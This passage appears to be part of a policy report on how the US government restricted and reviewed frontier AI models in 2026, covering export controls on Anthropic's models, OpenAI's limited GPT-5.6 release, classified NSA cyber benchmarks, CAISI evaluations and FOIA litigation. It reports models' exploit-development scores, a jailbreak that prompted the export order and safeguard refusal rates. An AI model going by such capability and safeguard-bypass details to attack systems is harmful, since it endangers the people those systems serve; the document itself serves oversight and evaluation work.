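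The government restored access to the models in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again to exempt Anthropic's foreign employees, along with organisations listed in an annex to the letter and their foreign employees. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, so Fable 5, which had the wider audience, remained unavailable (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). On June 30 Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026). Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen security in the meantime, but officials had no published standard for deciding when the models were safe enough.

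### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The government approached OpenAI before the launch, without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a single unnamed source who said that ONCD and the White House science office asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to a source.

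OpenAI confirmed on June 26, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. It said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month and knew that it might have to stagger the release. It had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

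OpenAI rated even the strongest version, Sol, below its highest level of cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. The limit also covered two cheaper versions. OpenAI described one of them, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on the market. OpenAI has an interest in describing its products as safe, and general performance is not the same as hacking ability. Still, the government apparently held back the whole family without distinguishing the strongest model from the weakest.

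Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 went on general release the next day, ending the restriction less than two weeks after the preview began.

The sequence closely resembles the one in section 3(b) of the executive order: the government got access to the model first, then selected partners, then the public. But the framework did not exist yet, and the NSA had no finished benchmark for designating the model. The government also went beyond the order's text, because OpenAI waited for permission before it moved from partners to the public, and section 3 has no such step.

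Giving the government early access to a model does not always lead to limits on its release. Google announced on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and Forlini mentions no delay or restriction.

### Who becomes a trusted partner

A trusted partner gets weeks of use before its competitors do. If the model is good at finding vulnerabilities, the partner can repair its systems before attackers have the same tool. Under the executive order, the developer and the government choose partners together to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. A separate provision directs CISA to help agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Neither provision includes a way to apply or criteria for accepting applicants.

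The June releases are the only detailed examples of how selection works. For Mythos 5, the government attached the list of permitted organisations to Lutnick's second letter. Tech Policy Press quoted the exemption for "entities identified in Annex A", and Anthropic described those entities as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Protect Democracy's lawyers wrote in September that neither the names nor the selection criteria were public.

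OpenAI told Fortune that it proposed customers for GPT-5.6 and the government gave feedback on the names (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI's blog post says only that partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could describe a simple notification. But Fortune and Axios both reported that the government had to approve each partner. Their reporting fits better with Altman's complaint that this was not the open launch his company had planned.

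Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has given a hypothetical example of how officials could abuse this power. Before an election, they might secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and reject its Democratic counterpart. There is no public evidence of a partisan choice, but nobody outside the process can check, because a rejected organisation may not know that officials considered it.

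### The report of rejected models

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on December 6, 2026, VandeHei (2026) made the broader claim that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He added that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that this resembles "a secret regulatory regime" in some ways. Most of the article is about the agency's alarm at AI progress towards breaking encryption.

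VandeHei, a co-founder of Axios with good access to officials and executives, wrote that he had gathered his information during a week in Washington and San Francisco. But he did not attribute the sentence about rejected models to anyone, even an unnamed official. He did not name a model or a company, give a date, or explain what a rejection involved. Officials might have told a company not to release a model, or they might have sent it back for stronger safeguards and later agreed to its release.

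The claim may also overlap with known events, since Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the GPT-5.6 family could by themselves account for the "several" models that the administration pulled back. But the word "rejected" and the remark about what the public does not know suggest something more. If there were further cases, a company might have quietly accepted a request from officials, or Commerce might have sent another confidential letter. For now, the only evidence of rejections beyond the documented June cases is one unattributed sentence.

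### Is this licensing in all but name?

Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in his October article for the legal website Lawfare. He had already made the argument at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He wrote that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do, because the administration determines what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. In his view, OpenAI's agreement to a limited launch was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

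People with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, described the order as involuntary licensing in practice. It complained mainly that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting a licence. According to Roytburg and Nolan, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, argued that the country had had an "informal" licensing system since Mythos, the model that Anthropic announced in April.

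On the other side, Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement in the order, which has no penalty for developers that don't take part. OpenAI presented its cooperation as a choice and contrasted it with Anthropic's situation. It hoped that a limited launch would be the fastest way to a broad one, which turned out to be a reasonable expectation. Companies also have their own reasons to take part, such as the NSA's expertise and the chance to sell to the government. The government issued the June 12 order in response to a reported flaw in one product, under a law that Congress passed in 2018. Conner conceded that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

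Whether this is licensing depends on what happens to a company that declines. A licence is more than a request because the law forbids the activity without it. Anthropic was under a licence requirement in this sense for 18 days, although it formally applied only to foreign users. If the officials' account is right, the company had first refused an informal request to pause, and the government then imposed the requirement. This is the best evidence for Conner's view, because it shows that at least one refusal had a legal consequence. But it is only one case, involving a model already on the market and a specific security claim.

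There is much less evidence about the framework itself. No company is publicly known to have refused a review since August, so outsiders can't tell whether the government would tolerate a refusal. "De facto licensing" describes the events of June and early July well, at least for models with the strongest hacking abilities. Whether it also describes the system that followed depends on the unpublished framework and on cases like those VandeHei mentioned without giving details.

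An ordinary licensing system would in some ways protect companies more, because it would normally have published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. Anthropic objected to the June order but supports a government power to block unsafe models, provided that it comes from a statute and a transparent, fair process. Rasser has proposed such a statute, under which a new agency would review models for 30 days before release. If there were an urgent threat, the agency could check a specific claim within 72 hours and impose a temporary remedy, such as a patch or narrower access, but it would have to issue a written decision within 30 days. The restriction would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and a company could go to court.

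### What a company could challenge in court

Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. This law requires agencies to consult the public before they issue most new rules, and lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from both parts. The exemption, in section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, covers the Commerce Department's functions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, with narrow exceptions.

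Anthropic's main complaint was that a narrow jailbreak with minor results did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Under ordinary law, a judge could have asked the government for its evidence and decided whether the order was a reasonable response. The export-control law generally prevents judges from doing this, so it would have ruled out Anthropic's most natural argument.

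A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution, or that the agency acted *ultra vires* (beyond its legal powers). The second argument rarely succeeds. Judges confine it to "extreme agency error", according to an older precedent summarized in Midpage's case digest, *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022). In the 2022 case, FedEx objected that the Commerce Department held it liable for helping customers break export rules even when it did not know about the violation. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against FedEx, partly because judges defer to the executive branch on national security, according to Justia's *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2022).

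The same court decided a second case that month. Commerce had put Changji Esquel, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region, on a list of restricted foreign buyers because it concluded that the company used forced labour. The company denied this and asked for an injunction, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. According to the D.C. Circuit (2022), a lower court had refused because it found the argument unlikely to succeed. The appeals court upheld the refusal (Midpage, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, 2022).

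The order against Anthropic was nevertheless more open to challenge than these two decisions, because Commerce had never treated the use of a hosted AI model as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on servers in the United States. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

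Commerce could answer that access to a model gives away part of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send the model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Software sold as object code, the form that a computer runs, can also be reverse engineered, yet the export rules do not treat showing it to a foreigner in the United States as an export. By analogy, the possibility of copying a model would not be enough to make access to it an export.

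Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raised a theory more favourable to the government. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model writes instructions for a cyberattack, its answer might count as such information, and sending it abroad would then be an export. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone build.

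The letter's geographical reach is another weakness. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he required a licence for every foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. His other legal basis, a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, is broader and may suit the government better. Mayer Brown also thought that public information about the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services.

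The first lawsuit came from Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that no statute authorised the order and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February in a decision that Rasser linked to the same doctrine.

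A week after Legion filed its complaint, Commerce lifted the controls. Courts generally dismiss a case once the disputed order is no longer in effect, although they can make an exception for disputes that are brief and likely to recur. The government could therefore withdraw a model for a few weeks, restore it, and avoid a ruling on whether it had the power to withdraw it.

Anthropic did better against the Defense Department, where a court issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the sanctions connected with the supply-chain designation, according to the digital rights group EFF. So a national security claim does not defeat every lawsuit, but that designation rested on different legal powers.

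A request like the one to OpenAI would be harder still to challenge. A judge needs a decision to review, and a company that agrees to a request has received no order. The company also cannot sue to enforce the 30-day limit or the promise that no licence is required, because under section 5, the executive order creates no enforceable rights. It could try to prove that the request was a threat, but it would need evidence of what officials said in private, and OpenAI had publicly described its cooperation as voluntary.

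## When are test results classified, and what is published?

The US government can classify a test result that it produced or controls if an authorised official can describe how disclosing the result would damage national security. It generally cannot classify a model that a company built for itself. The government has published cyber scores for several Chinese models, and has included American models mostly for comparison. It has published no results from the NSA's classified benchmark.

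### Who may classify information, and on what grounds

Obama (2009), in *Classified National Security Information*, set the rules that still appear to apply. Under this document, Executive Order 13526, information has to meet four conditions before anyone may classify it:

- The person classifying it holds original classification authority, the power to decide that something is secret in the first place.
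- The US government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- It belongs to one of eight subject categories.
- The official determines that its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

At least three of the categories could cover a hacking test: intelligence methods and cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems important to national security. These categories are broad, so they limit what officials can classify less than the conditions on government ownership and damage do.

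Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could cause damage, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". An official who is unsure which level applies must choose the lower one. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify something at all must leave it unclassified, although nobody can enforce this rule in court.

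The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials whom the President designates can classify information. Some of them can delegate this power in writing to named officials or positions. The staff who run a test don't need the power themselves, because they can apply a decision that another official has already made. They do this when they summarise classified material or follow an agency's written classification guide, which is called derivative classification. An agency that wanted every score on its benchmark to be Secret could put that in its guide before testing the first model.

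Officials must also set a date or event for declassification. The default is ten years if they can't settle on an earlier one, and they can extend it to 25 for sensitive material. For a hacking test, the event might be a software maker repairing the last vulnerability used in the tasks.

Obama prohibited officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Suppose government testers find nothing wrong with a model's safeguards, and a hobbyist defeats them a day after release. Officials are not allowed to classify the test report to hide the testers' failure. But if the report describes a secret method of attack, officials have a lawful reason to classify that part, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether embarrassment influenced the decision.

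People with authorised access who think information is improperly classified are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. Agencies must protect them from retribution and offer an impartial review, with a right of appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. A sceptical NSA analyst with access to a document can use this process, but a member of the public who has never seen it cannot.

### A model that solves 18 of 20 tasks

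Suppose a company gives the NSA access to an unreleased model, the model solves 18 of 20 classified hacking tasks, and a model must solve at least 15 to count as a covered frontier model. These numbers are invented, but under the rules in Obama's order it is fairly clear whether most parts of such a test can be classified.

| Part of the test | Can the government classify it? | Who may see it? |
|---|---|---|
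| The model | Generally not, if the company developed it independently | Anyone the company allows, subject to other laws |
| The 20 tasks | Yes, if disclosure would reveal secret methods or vulnerabilities | Cleared people who need them for their work |
| The model's answers | Yes, if they reveal the tasks or other secrets | Cleared people, unless the agency releases them |
| The score of 18 | Yes, if an official can describe the damage from disclosing it | Anyone, if the agency leaves it unclassified and publishes it |
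| The threshold of 15 | Yes, if disclosing it would cause damage | Cleared officials, and any cleared company staff they brief |
| The decision that the model is covered | Possibly | The company, if officials tell it, and others if the decision is unclassified |

The model fails the ownership condition because the company made it without the government. A copy installed on a classified NSA computer is a harder case, because the agency controls that copy and may restrict access to the machine. The company still has the original, though, and can keep selling it. If an agency paid for a special version, it could argue that the company had produced that version for the government. Officials can also restrict a model without classifying it, as Commerce did with its export-control order against Anthropic.

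The model's answers are easier to classify because the NSA obtained them in its own test. An exploit usually shows which vulnerability it attacks, so it could reveal the task. But the company might later ask the same model to examine the same public program and get an identical exploit. The government would not have produced or controlled that copy, so the ownership condition would protect it from classification. The NSA can keep its own record of a vulnerability secret, but others can still find the vulnerability independently.

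The score is the most debatable part. "18 of 20" doesn't reveal what the tasks were or which two the model failed. An official might argue that foreign spies could use the number to work out which model is worth stealing. But CAISI has published hacking scores for named American models, so a high score does not have to be secret. The official would need to explain what spies could learn from a score on these particular tasks that they couldn't learn from the published scores.

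A combination of harmless facts can also be classified if it reveals something sensitive that the separate facts do not. Suppose the government announced that a model that solved 18 tasks was covered and one that solved 14 was not. Anyone could work out that the threshold was between 15 and 18, and each further announcement could narrow the range. If the threshold needs protection, officials have a reason to withhold either the scores or the decisions, even though neither would reveal it alone.

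But Obama also told officials to separate secret from non-secret material where practicable. They must mark which portions of a document are classified, and put a small classified part in an addendum so that the rest can circulate more widely. The NSA could therefore describe the model and the kind of test in an unclassified summary, and keep the tasks in the addendum. It might also be able to include the score in the summary, depending on how much that revealed about the threshold.

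The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret US benchmark for identifying powerful models with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for its risk tiers. Cooley presumes that the American agencies will update their process as models improve. A company may therefore be unable to tell whether its next model will be covered, even if it knows how officials treated the last one.

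The government would find it hard to keep its decisions about whether individual models are covered to itself. A developer can ask about its own model, and the review framework would work poorly if officials never answered. Trusted partners might also guess the answer from receiving the model early. Neither executive order requires the government to tell anyone else.

Obama's order gives foreign government information extra protection by presuming that its unauthorised disclosure would damage national security. If the British government supplied some of the 20 tasks in confidence, American officials could rely on that presumption when arguing that disclosing them would cause damage.

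### How results reach the company

A person may see classified information only if an agency has granted them a clearance, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for their work. Most staff at an AI company have no clearance, including many of the engineers who would have to repair its safeguards.

In the hypothetical test, the NSA could brief a few of the company's cleared employees in a secure room. They might learn that the model was especially good at attacking one kind of industrial equipment. But if that fact was classified, they could not tell uncleared colleagues, even to explain why a new safeguard was urgent. An unclassified summary specific enough to act on would be more useful. Government testers could also look for the same ability in an unclassified test and give the company those results.

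Obama made an exception for emergencies that lets an agency head disclose classified information to people without clearances to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information remains classified. The exception might help if testers discovered that a model could disable hospital equipment and thought an attack was imminent, but it is not meant for routine feedback.

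In Executive Order 14409, Trump told agencies to share benchmark assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". He did not specify what they must share, so a company could get a yes or no, the score, a full list of the tasks its model solved, or nothing. He also set no deadline for telling a company its result, and did not specify which researchers qualify or whether a developer may see a competitor's assessment.

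It is unclear who decides when sharing is appropriate. Senator Budd wrote that the order leaves this to the NSA's director. But in the White House's text, the phrase "such a determination," which describes what the director decides, follows a sentence about both the threshold and sharing. It most naturally refers to determining which models are covered. If so, the agencies that run the benchmark may have to agree among themselves on what to share.

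A company that receives an unclassified score may still not be free to publish it. CAISI and the developers exchange results confidentially, and the order on covered frontier models also calls for nondisclosure terms. The government also doesn't publish everything it leaves unclassified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about the review framework, which an official had called unclassified.

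### The published evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published at least five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. In the first, it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and found the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, according to NIST. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American models.

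The next evaluation, in spring 2026, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro and included 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University (CAISI, 2026). CAISI estimated from a subset of the puzzles that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve 32%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 46%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

To combine results from different tests, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

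p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task therefore has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converts ability into points, so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Across all five subjects in the evaluation, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 had 800. This 460-point lead means GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

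CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier overall. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI said it had committed to its set of tests in advance, which makes it less likely that it picked them to make the Chinese model look bad.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains much more detail on hacking. Besides the puzzles, the center used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It can reach up to 16 markers of progress per vulnerability, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice, and its score is the percentage of markers it reaches.

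| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the puzzles. Whether a model passes a cyber threshold can therefore depend a lot on which tests officials use and how they combine them.

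CAISI also examined GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involved producing exploits without a clearly criminal purpose. Because Z.ai published the model's weights, people who run it themselves can remove its safeguards entirely.

In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, NIST reported that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The testers also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2.

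Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it initial access. They noted that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that its builders had deliberately left a path to the goal.

### What has CAISI published about American models?

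American models appear in these evaluations as comparisons. In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on two unreleased American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI does not appear to have published a comparable report on any American model in 2026.

This public record is small compared with the more than 40 evaluations that NIST had counted under CAISI's agreements by May 2026. That total probably excludes the evaluations of Chinese models, because CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 by downloading their public weights, without an agreement. Most of the 40 are therefore likely to be unpublished tests of American models.

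CAISI reports so differently on American and Chinese models partly because it promised American developers confidential exchanges of results and depends on them for early access. It has no such relationship with the developers of the Chinese models it downloads. The comparisons also suit the administration, since they show American companies ahead. CAISI's mandate doesn't explain the difference, because it covers American systems as well as those of adversaries.

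The GLM-5.2 assessment shows that CAISI can publish sensitive-sounding results about American companies. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, switched off, which ordinary customers could not have done. It still published their exploit scores by name. The models' trained refusals remained active, so their full abilities may have been greater than the scores suggest.

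NIST was less specific in the text of its Kimi K3 assessment, referring only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that these unnamed models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench. None of the three American models in the GLM-5.2 assessment had scored above 57.2%. Unless the test conditions changed considerably, the unnamed group must have included at least one model stronger than those three, but readers cannot tell which company made it or how much stronger it was.

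It is also unclear when CAISI stopped publishing evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a June 9 Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order. Yet CAISI (2026) released its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17 and its Kimi K3 assessment six days later. The Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November said the center had stopped publishing its research. The pause may have covered only American models at first, officials may have made exceptions, or the complete halt may have begun later. No public order shows which explanation is right.

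### What companies report

Companies can fill some of this gap in their system cards and public statements. Classification rules allow them to publish their own tests of their models. They can also publish a government result if it is unclassified and their agreement permits it. An employee with a security clearance who learns a classified score may not put it in a system card, even if the company's own test produced a similar number.

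Readers who are told only that the government tested a model can't know whether the testers measured how well it hacks, tried to get past its safeguards, or looked for flaws in the product around it. Good results in one of these tests are weak evidence of good results in the others.

Anthropic's June 2026 statement about Fable 5 described attacks on the model's safeguards but included no government score for its hacking ability. The statement also did not distinguish the government's testing from testing by others.

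### What can an outsider check?

Outsiders, such as a well-equipped university, can repeat much of CAISI's testing of Chinese models and check whether they get similar scores. The weights of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 are public, and so are ExploitBench and the capture-the-flag tasks. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also disclosed the software that let the model use tools, the chips used, and the limit on text or messages per task.

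The American scores are harder to verify. A researcher can run the same tasks through a company's ordinary service, but the service's filters may block some of them. Only someone with CAISI's special access could repeat the test under the same conditions.

Repeating a test matters even when the tester is competent and honest. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own assessment, but the later joint assessment lists 24%. The joint assessment does not explain the change, which might come from chance or a different set-up. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion that GLM-5.2 was behind the American models, but a difference of that size could change whether a model near a fixed threshold counted as covered.

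Some of CAISI's tests are also private, including the 30 malicious requests it used on GLM-5.2. But readers have a description of those requests and the overall results, so they can judge whether the method seems reasonable. They have neither the tasks nor any scores from the NSA's benchmark, so they cannot estimate how it compares with ExploitBench or tell whether Mythos Preview's published score of 57.2% would be near the threshold.

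## Can the public get the rules through freedom of information law?

So far the public can't get the rules this way. In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies for the review framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and in September it sued them. On October 30 the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from release. No court appears to have ruled on that refusal yet.

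### How a request works

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under FOIA, without giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 business days to tell the requester what it will release. A requester whose main activity is informing the public can also ask for expedited processing of an urgent request, and the agency has ten calendar days to decide whether to grant it. If the agency refuses to release the records or doesn't answer, the requester can sue in federal court, usually after appealing within the agency. The court can order the agency to release anything it has wrongly withheld.

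Agencies often miss these deadlines. People filed a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year, and the backlog reached an all-time high, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

FOIA doesn't cover everyone involved in AI testing. It doesn't apply to Congress, the courts or the president, according to a guide from the National Security Archive, a research group that specialises in declassified documents. It doesn't apply to AI companies either. The Office of the National Cyber Director accepts requests even though it is part of the president's executive office, but it does not process them for the White House Office, which houses the president's closest aides, according to its *FOIA and Legal* page. A record that exists only in those aides' files may therefore be impossible to get.

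Congress has listed nine kinds of information that agencies may withhold. Since 2016, an agency has also had to foresee some harm from disclosing the information to withhold it, unless another law prohibits disclosure. The agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

### The four exemptions in this dispute

Exemption 1 protects national security secrets. Training slides in the Department of Justice's *National Security Classification and Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act* set out a two-part test. An executive order must authorise secrecy in the interest of defence or foreign policy, and the information must be "in fact properly classified" under that order. Marking information "Secret" is therefore not enough if officials did not follow the classification rules.

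Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. One of the broadest such statutes is the National Security Agency Act of 1959. Section 6 of the Act provides that no law requires the NSA to disclose its organisation, its functions or any information about its activities. The NSA could probably use this to withhold a model's benchmark score even if the score were unclassified.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is narrower. Congress wanted companies to tell the government about attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of lawsuits or publicity, so it exempted the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" they share from FOIA. An indicator might be the internet address an attacker used or a description of a security flaw. Courts occasionally disagree about whether a statute qualifies under Exemption 3, as the Department of Justice acknowledges in its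 list of statutes that courts have considered.

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information that someone outside the government has supplied. Lower courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause a business substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A lab's customer list fits this description well, and the internal documents that a lab gives CAISI in confidence might too.

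Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal papers that they could also keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. It covers drafts and discussions that come before a decision, confidential legal advice, and communications with the president and his close advisers. Its main purpose is to let officials argue frankly and change their minds. It gives less protection to a finished policy that an agency already applies to people.

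A requester who has never seen a document can hardly argue that an exemption doesn't apply to it. Courts therefore usually make the agency produce a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and states the reason for withholding it. The name comes from the 1973 appeals court case *Vaughn v. Rosen*.

Sometimes an agency refuses to confirm or deny that it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The Department of Justice considers this response adequate protection in most situations where admitting that a record exists would itself do harm. The NSA might answer this way if someone asked whether it had tested a particular unreleased model.

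Requesters can face several of these obstacles in one case. In *National Security Counselors et al v. Central Intelligence Agency*, the parties were still disputing 95 records in a Vaughn index and a Glomar response about records lost at the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. The judge also ordered the government to give the court an unredacted copy of one document to inspect in private.

### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

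Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on August 4 that only participating companies would get the details. On August 7, Protect Democracy, which describes itself as a non-partisan group working to stop the United States from becoming more authoritarian, wrote to ONCD, the Treasury, the White House science office and the Commerce Department's export-control office (BIS).

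Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the full text of the framework, the names of the companies that had joined or might join it, and the legal authority behind it. It also asked for equivalent records about GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The group did not write to the NSA, which could have relied on the 1959 act.

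The agencies were slow to respond. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". Its own figures partly support this explanation. In the third quarter of the fiscal year, it processed 110 requests and received only 13, but still had a backlog of 144 (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). The science office replied that it could not accept a request as an attachment and asked for the text to be pasted into an email. By the end of August, neither BIS nor the Treasury had acknowledged the request, according to a sworn declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026).

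The group filed its lawsuit, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, in the federal district court in Washington on September 1. It alleged that the administration had created a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for AI without identifying any statute that expressly authorised the framework. It also raised the possibility that officials were choosing who got early access to models through favouritism or undue influence, but the complaint contains no example of a partner chosen corruptly. The administration could answer that it needs no special statute to run a programme that companies join voluntarily.

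Protect Democracy told the court that it wanted only the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", not classified information, the benchmark or the threshold. The request looked modest because it covered rules and names but no hacking methods. But limiting it to unclassified material also gave the government an obvious answer, which was to show that the rules and names were classified too.

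On the same day, the group asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order meant to prevent harm while a case is pending. It wanted the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to release the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30, when the 2015 information-sharing law was due to expire unless Congress extended it. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that Congress needed to know how the clearinghouse worked before deciding on an extension. It also argued that each month's delay made the records less useful because new models were going through the review all the time.

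Preliminary injunctions are uncommon in FOIA cases, as the group conceded, but judges have granted them when records would lose their value after a particular date. The group cited orders for records on the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping, on the census before it ended, and on a president's impeachment before the trial was over. Such an order mainly makes an agency work faster. The agency can still withhold material under FOIA's exemptions, so a requester may quickly receive pages that are fully redacted.

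By September 15 the science office had released 132 pages. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy from Protect Democracy, published screenshots of page after page of grey boxes. Almost the only new information in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) is that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

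Also on September 15, the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request, dropping its broader demand for records naming every company that had joined, or might join, either programme. It still wanted the framework and the legal authority for both programmes, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE that officials had given to AI companies, and the documents that identified trusted partners.

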